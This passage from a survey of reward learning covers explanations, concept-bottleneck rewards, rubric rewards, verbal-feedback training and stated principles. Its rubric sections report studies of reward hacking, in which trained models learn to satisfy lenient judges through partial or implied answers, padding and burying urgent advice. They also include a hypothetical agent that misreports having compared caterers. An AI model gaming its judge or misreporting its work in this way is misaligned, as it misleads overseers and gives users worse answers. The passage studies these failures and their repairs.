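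The inference fails if the organiser leaves out something that matters. Suppose the true values are 2 for bright, 1 for central and −2 for expensive. The organiser still prefers hall A, by 1 point, and may well mention only the light, because the price counted against the choice. But hall A would lose by 1 point if the locations were swapped, so one of the four training pairs is wrong, and the true values are not among the six that remain. People explaining a choice probably tend to give the reasons for it and leave out those against it, so this kind of error could be common.

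Peng and colleagues tested the method on choosing mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. With simulated answers, it learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than comparisons alone required, especially when only one feature mattered. They then asked 36 people 30 questions each, with 12 people for each type of question. Training on their answers gave similar results. But the researchers had taught the participants to calculate a mushroom's score from a given reward function, which also told them which features mattered, so the answers did not express their own tastes.

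People who answered all the questions did not take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration than people who only chose a mushroom. With 12 people per group, though, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. A third group, which chose mushrooms and rated features but wrote no descriptions, did take longer and report more frustration, even though it had less to do than the group that answered everything. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing what matters feels more natural, but chance differences between small groups are another plausible explanation.

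*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that infers less from what a person leaves unmentioned. The person watches one robot trajectory and suggests a change, such as "move farther from the stove". The method infers that this change would help more than any other the person could have suggested, but it does not assume that the others are irrelevant. That inference would be correct for the organiser above, who would gain most from making hall B brighter.

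Ten people used the language method with a real robot arm that had to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. They rated the method 23.9% higher on average than learning from comparisons, and each answer took 11.3% less time, including typing. Some of the time saved presumably comes from watching one trajectory instead of two. Six people found the language method convenient, and eight found the comparisons convenient. Preparing the robot also took 321 trajectories and about 500 sentences describing differences between them.

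### A reward made of named concepts

The same idea can be built into a reward model for chatbots. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can read and then makes its decision from those concepts alone. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use ten: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward for reply y to prompt x is

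r(x, y) = w₁(x) · c₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(x) · c₁₀(x, y)

where each c is a concept score and each w is a weight that depends only on the prompt. If a question about medicine gives correctness a weight of 0.6 and readability 0.1, a reply that is 1 point more correct and 2 points less readable scores 0.4 higher. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that 60% of raters prefer it. A developer can read off why, which an ordinary reward model does not allow.

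Labels for ten concepts are expensive. The dataset has about 64,000 prompts, so labelling one pair of replies per prompt would take 640,000 judgements, each on which reply is better on one concept. Laguna and colleagues therefore buy labels in batches, choosing those with the highest expected information gain:

gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

The averages run over different versions of the model that fit the data so far. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order.) Suppose half of the versions give a 90% chance that the first reply is more honest and the other half give 10%. The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each version's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected gain from a label is the difference, 0.53 bits. If every version predicts 50%, perhaps because the two replies are equally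 honest, the gain is zero and a label would not help tell the versions apart.

Choosing labels this way improved the accuracy of the concept predictions faster than choosing at random. Picking the labels with the most variable predictions made little difference. The model predicted preferences about equally well under every strategy, so the extra concept accuracy only made it easier to interpret.

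The experiment provides little evidence about human preferences, because GPT-4o supplied all the concept labels. The researchers calculated which reply was "preferred" as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts. This guaranteed that the ten concepts were sufficient to determine the preferred reply, but whether they are sufficient is one of the main things a developer would need to find out.

### Missing and mislabelled concepts

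If the organiser chose a hall for its step-free entrance and no concept covers accessibility, a concept-based reward either loses accuracy or attributes the preference to other concepts that happen to correlate with accessibility. The loss of accuracy can be large, as results from image classification show. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on face images with 256 classes but only six yes-or-no concepts, which have just 64 possible combinations, too few to tell the classes apart. A standard bottleneck model classified 28% of the images correctly, and a model with richer concept representations classified 35%. On bird images, where the list of 112 concepts was much more complete, the same two models scored 75% and 80%.

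Wrong labels are a separate problem. Penaloza and colleagues found that they could reduce performance by up to 25%. Some errors come from careless or uncertain labellers, and others from training, for example when cropping a photograph removes the bird's tail but leaves the label "long tail". In one test, the researchers flipped labels more often when labellers had been less confident. A developer who checked only the final decisions would miss most of the damage, because the standard model's accuracy on birds fell only from 75.3% to 73.3%, while the ranking score for its concept predictions fell from 0.94 to 0.88 (1 is perfect).

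Their remedy borrows from DPO. Standard training treats the recorded label as correct, while theirs assumes only that it is better than a label sampled from the model. Their method reached 79.3% accuracy with the same flipped labels and 80.0% without them. They also prove that wrong labels distort their updates less than they distort standard updates. The proof relies on their updates being smaller in general, but a lower learning rate would also shrink standard updates, so the experiments are better evidence. They did not apply the remedy to a reward model.

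### Information that leaks past the concepts

A concept score can also carry information unrelated to the concept. If raters like flattery but the list has no concept for it, training can slightly raise the helpfulness score of flattering replies. The reward will then favour flattery while appearing to favour helpfulness. Concept accuracy may not reveal this, because the labels record only the order of the two replies. When the flattering reply is also the more helpful one, raising its score further does not change that order.

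*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage of information about the final decision from leakage of information about other concepts. Leakage is impossible if the model learns the concepts separately and passes on only a yes or no for each. Continuous scores allow leakage, especially when training puts little weight on the concept labels. Laguna and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their reward model, which uses continuous scores and learns concepts and preferences together. Guan and colleagues also use continuous attribute scores, but their network learns them only from rankings of the attribute, so training does not encourage it to encode a user's preferences in them.

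One way to detect leakage is to predict the final decision from concepts that should be irrelevant to it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends this test to the whole set of concepts. If the predicted concepts are more informative than the true ones, they contain extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a related check that shuffles the concepts, after which a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance. An earlier model that learns without concept labels leaked strongly through its continuous scores. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, even though it accounts for how concepts depend on one another.

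When the list of named concepts is incomplete, preventing leakage by limiting the final decision to those concepts can substantially reduce accuracy, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). But allowing leakage makes corrections less reliable, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out. For example, a developer who lowers a wrong helpfulness score might also change how the model treats flattery.

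### One word with several meanings

Even correct labels can fail if people use the same word to mean different things. Suppose half the labellers take "soft" to mean quiet and the other half take it to mean smooth. One clip shows a quiet but jerky walk, and another shows a loud but smooth one. Each clip wins half the comparisons between them, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them the same softness score. A user who wants quiet steps cannot get them by asking for softer ones, because the scale does not distinguish the two walks. A developer could offer "quiet" and "smooth" as separate attributes, but only after noticing the disagreement.

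Labels from a program can also differ from people's labels, even for attributes that seem easy to measure. Dong and colleagues trained a hopping robot to vary its speed and jump height, once with labels from a script and once with labels from people. Human evaluators then ranked three videos from the weakest to the strongest setting of an attribute. Their ranking matched the intended order 95% of the time when the robot was trained on human labels, and 85% when it was trained on the script's. Yet the robot trained on the script's labels matched its targets better according to its own learned scores. Such scores are therefore a poor substitute for asking people whether the behaviour changed as they intended.

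No script could measure "humanness", but the evaluators ordered 93% of the videos correctly for a simple walking robot and 73% for a more complex humanoid. This suggests that people agree enough on what "humanness" means for the concept to be usable, at least when the settings are far apart. Guan and colleagues allow for users who need a new concept, but those users may have to label the clips themselves. The chatbot reward model uses GPT-4o's interpretation of all ten words for every user.

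### Named reasons on multi-step tasks

Peng and colleagues chose a setting without credit assignment or long-term planning, and Laguna and colleagues scored single replies. The work on robots covers many time steps. For example, Dong and colleagues ran a walking robot for 800 time steps and changed the requested speed and torso height every 200, and the robot followed the changes closely. But speed and torso height are visible at every moment, so the robot does not have to plan for delayed effects.

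Longer clips also cause a problem when scores are added up. If a robot walks exactly the same way for twice as long, its softness score doubles, although the walk is no softer. Dong and colleagues avoid this by having a network score the clip as a whole. They also criticise Guan and colleagues' single-moment reward for ignoring the rest of the trajectory.

The most direct test of stated reasons on multi-step tasks is *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). A simulated robot arm must handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube is always red when the arm picks it up, so a comparison cannot show whether size or colour matters. Each comparison therefore comes with the reason "the cube is larger". The method represents trajectories and reasons as vectors and splits each trajectory's reward into a part that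 lies along the reason and a remainder. Training fits the preference using the first part and penalises any difference between the remainders.

The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward ranked the right trajectory higher. These results come from training on two tasks together, with picking up as the test:

| Training | Robot's internal measurements | Camera images |
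|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 60% | 17% |
| Reasons added, adapted from Peng and colleagues | 62% | 29% |
| Reward split along the reason | 82% | 71% |

With a reward at 17%, the arm would usually learn to pick up the wrong cube. The middle row shows that adding reasons to the data was not enough. The instruction already mentioned "the larger cube", so much of the gain must come from how the method uses the reason. Hwang and colleagues also found that reasons for a quarter of the comparisons were enough for 78% accuracy with internal measurements, and that varied wording did no harm. But a program generated the reasons, and they were always true. The researchers say reasons from people may be noisy or costly.

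A reason given for a whole trajectory, such as "because the speakers were lively", does not solve credit assignment, because it does not identify the step where the agent chose the speakers. None of these studies tested concept feedback on a language agent that has to search, book and pay over many turns.

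## Rubrics, written criticism and stated principles

Some goals are too specific for a general concept such as helpfulness and too vague for a formula. A rubric states them as a list of sentences about one task, and a language model judges whether the output meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn these verdicts into a training reward:

reward = Σ wⱼ cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

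where cⱼ is 1 if the output meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight.

Take the two workshop attempts from the earlier example, where A sends invitations too early but delights the attendees, and B is orderly but dull. A five-line rubric could score them as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books a room before inviting anyone | 3 | no | yes |
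| Stays within the budget | 3 | yes | yes |
| Chooses speakers whose topics suit the audience | 3 | yes | no |
| Leaves time for questions and conversation | 2 | yes | no |
| Sends a clear programme a week ahead | 1 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 8/12 = 0.67 | 7/12 = 0.58 |

The first two lines could be part of a reward machine, but the third requires judging whether a topic suits an audience, which no simple program can do. A language model can make a reasonable guess as soon as the agent picks the speakers. The rubric's author still has to predict that suitable topics and time for conversation would make attendees want to return.

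The five verdicts contain more information than a comparison, but the total discards much of it. For example, an agent that overspends and forgets the programme also scores 0.67. Training only on the total for the whole attempt still rewards A's premature invitations.

### Results on medical questions

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Another model wrote a rubric for each question, usually with access to a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. In the version that did best overall, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave each reply a single rating from 1 to 10, rather than a weighted sum of scores for each criterion.

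One experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. These are scores on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians:

| Training reward | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped in both columns. They also helped when GPT-4o-mini wrote them without reference answers (32.7%, compared with 34.8% for rubrics by human experts), so the gain doesn't depend on a stronger model writing them. But in the main comparisons GPT-4o-mini judged the replies in both training and the final evaluation, so some of the gains may be specific to that judge.

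Removing the labels that marked rubric criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about mistakes to avoid made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes will matter.

### Rubrics for research reports

*DR Tulu* (2025, published at ICML 2026) applies rubrics to a longer task, in which an agent searches for information over many steps and writes a long answer with sources. The rubrics change during training to keep up with what the agent has learned to do. On average over four benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 15.6% higher than Tongyi DR, an open research agent, and 0.7% higher than OpenAI's research agent. It cost about a thousandth as much per question as OpenAI's.

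These figures compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the rubrics. At least two of the four benchmarks, HealthBench and ResearchQA, also use rubrics for marking, which favours an agent trained with rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) makes a better-controlled comparison by training the same agent with rubrics from different sources. The agent did better with rubrics from a model trained by reinforcement learning using human preferences than with general rubrics written by people or rubrics written by GPT-5. Preference comparisons can therefore help to produce structured feedback as well as serve as an alternative to it.

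A rubric for the finished report is still an outcome reward, because it doesn't identify the search that went wrong. Developers can combine it with more precise signals. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining rubric rewards with automatically checkable rewards worked better than using either alone. In the workshop, a reward machine could enforce the first two lines, and the judge model could handle the other three.

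### How training exploits a rubric

Judge models make mistakes, and training finds them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The table gives the share that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected:

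| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria when judging replies the model wrote before training. A judge's accuracy on ordinary replies is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy during training, because the policy learns to write replies that the judge misjudges.

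The judge made three kinds of error about equally often. It accepted replies that met only part of a criterion, replies that only implied what the criterion required, and replies that offered a related idea instead. Suppose a rubric for planning a workshop requires quotes from two caterers, but the agent contacts only one and reports that it chose the lunch "after considering the options". A lenient judge might accept this. Giving the judge the agent's email records would help more here than rewording the criterion.

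A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward a bad reply if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding something. This imbalance plausibly explains the decline, because rubric writers can list what a good answer contains much more easily than all the ways it can go wrong, but Mahmoud and colleagues don't prove that it was the cause.

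*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points to another cause, which is adding the points for each criterion into one score. A workshop agent that overspends but meets the other four criteria gets 9/12, or 0.75, and so scores higher than both A and B. The researchers found the same problem in medical advice. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the kind of rubric used in training from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one reply, the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters.

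The incentive was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's replies, adding an item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Cutting the replies by 42% did not make them meet the physicians' criteria any better, so length was not the main cause.

### How well the repairs work

The same researchers propose grouping the criteria, so that a reply earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. Suppose the workshop's first two criteria form one group and the other three form another, and each group has a weight of 6. The overspending attempt's score falls from 0.75 to 0.5, but attempt A's falls from 0.67 to 0 because it misses one criterion in each group. Strict grouping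 can therefore recreate the all-or-nothing problem for a weak agent, because a partly correct attempt can score the same as one that gets everything wrong.

In the medical experiment, grouping with failure clauses raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Imitating example replies from the same collection raised this score above 54.1, with similar rubric scores, but accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. For this task, the repaired reinforcement learning was arguably worse than imitation.

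Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, instead ignore a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick pays off every time. All replies to the same prompt face the same selection, which keeps their scores comparable. The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter model did according to a stronger judge that took no part in training:

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
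|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half the criteria ignored | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Ending the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. The peak is hard to find because the training judge's score keeps rising after it.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find it without a second judge. They put the rubric in the prompt, let the model write replies, and measure how much less likely the model would be to write the same replies without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. The gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's peak. But the panel's score came from the same rubric, so the method cannot detect harm that the rubric doesn't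 mention.

Other methods change the criteria themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the criteria before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the policy's errors. Both methods have to find an omission before they can repair it.

### Training on criticism without a score

A written criticism can mention something that no rubric anticipated. Suppose a reviewer writes of attempt A: "Lively speakers, but you invited them before you had a room." Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, order training methods by how much of such a judgement they preserve:

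| Method | What training keeps |
|---|---|
| Conditioning on feedback | the full text |
| Self-improvement | the attempts that pass a filter |
| Step rewards | a number for each step |
| Preference training | which attempt was better |

How much this compression matters depends on the purpose. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) analysed a dataset containing comparisons, scores and comments. The comparisons carried most of the information needed to recover the overall preference and the comments added little, which is unsurprising when the target is itself a preference. The survey concludes that comments are more useful for specific improvements, such as locating an error in a chain of reasoning.

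The feedback-conditional policy keeps the full text. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train it in two stages:

1. The model answers questions, and a critic (here GPT-5-nano) comments on each answer.
2. The comment goes in front of the question, and the model learns to reproduce the answer that received it. It learns from bad answers too, because their comments describe them as bad.
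3. The model then answers new questions with a favourable comment in front, such as "accurate and clear".
4. The critic comments on these answers, and training continues with the new comments.

The first two steps form the offline stage, and the last two repeat. In the notation of the DPO derivation, with c for the comment, the offline stage aims at

π(y|s, c) = ρ(y|s) · p(c|s, y) / Z(s, c)

where p(c|s, y) is the probability that the critic gives comment c to answer y. This is the reference policy reweighted towards answers likely to earn that comment. Suppose 20% of a model's workshop plans are good, and the critic praises 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. After the offline stage, a request for a plan that will earn praise gives a good one 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, of the time. Another perfect round of training would raise this to 95%.

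Luo and colleagues tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO used numerical scores from the same critic. The average accuracies were:

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Imitating correct answers | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Comments, offline stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
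| Comments, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Training with comments worked about as well as the best training with scores. That is a good result for such a simple method, but it doesn't show that the extra information in comments helps, because the tasks mostly have a single right answer, which a score can capture. Luo and colleagues say the method needs no verifier or data filtering, yet their offline stage used only questions that had received both right and wrong answers, and picked one of each. They leave multi-turn tasks to future work.

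Earlier attempts had trouble with longer comments. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) matched PPO on summarising with about a fifth of the data, using labels such as "Excellent" and "Horrible". When they switched to free-form comments, the model did no better than before training. The example comments from Luo and colleagues are also only a sentence or two long, so it is unclear how well the method would handle a page of criticism of a 20-step task.

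### When the criticism is wrong

A model that learns to match its behaviour to comments will also match it to bad ones. Luo and colleagues' model answered 68.5% of one set of mathematics problems correctly when given a favourable comment first, but only 17.1% when the comment called the answer incoherent and incomplete. The untrained model answered 63.8% correctly. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on criticism may follow it even when it is incorrect. If a user wrongly insists that the workshop's budget has run out, such an agent may cancel the lunch instead of checking the account.

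Wrong comments can also distort training. In the example above, suppose a few bad plans are worded so confidently that the critic always praises them, while it praises good plans only 90% of the time. Each round then raises the ratio of these bad plans to good ones by about 11%, and 20 rounds raise it about eightfold. Luo and colleagues argue that their method avoids reward hacking because it matched GRPO's accuracy despite receiving lower scores from the critic. This is encouraging, but training on comments still rewards whatever the critic praises.

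Even accurate comments can have side effects. When the favourable comments included praise for conciseness, answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length.

One safeguard is to use criticism to find better attempts but a separate reward to train the model. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for product recommendations. A simulated customer explains what is wrong with a suggestion, the model tries again, and GRPO trains on both attempts. The reward depends on which product the real customer chose next, so the second attempt earns nothing if a misleading comment leads to another wrong product. The trained model works without comments. This method improved recommendations on three sets of Amazon reviews, but a workshop has no recorded right answer against which to check a second attempt.

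### Principles for unforeseen cases

Suppose the workshop agent emails 200 caterers to find the cheapest lunch. Doing so meets every line of the rubric, and no reviewer has criticised it before. A principle such as "don't waste other people's time" covers the case, provided the agent recognises that it applies.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains models on principles of this kind. A model criticises and revises its own replies using a written list of principles, called the constitution, and is then trained on the revised replies. The model also compares pairs of replies using the same principles, and those comparisons supply a reward. Although the principles are general, the model still learns them from examples and preferences, so what it learns depends on how well it applied them when it produced those examples. Tayal and colleagues note that self-criticism works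 less well when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update removes much of the detailed style guidance and includes the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions under harm minimisation. The 200 emails would fall under care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

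The evidence that models generalise from such principles is mostly indirect. A direct test would train one model on examples together with the principles behind them and another on the examples alone, then compare the two in unfamiliar situations. None of the rubric or criticism experiments above does this, but two of their results are relevant:

- Gunjal and colleagues also tried one general rubric for every question, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information. It worked less well than rubrics for individual questions. General statements may therefore be a weak training signal unless something first works out what they mean in each case.
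- When the comment in front of a question mentioned code, 74.3% of answers from the model of Luo and colleagues contained code, compared with 22.7% under a favourable comment that didn't. Models can clearly learn to follow descriptions in words, but these comments came from the training data, and including code is much easier to recognise than wasting someone's time.

OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

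The choice of examples also affects what a model can learn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations support the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example in which an organiser wants to threaten people who haven't registered would have this weakness, because nearly any set of values rules out the threat. A more informative example would cover how many reminders the agent may send when the organiser wants a full hall and the recipients want to be left alone.
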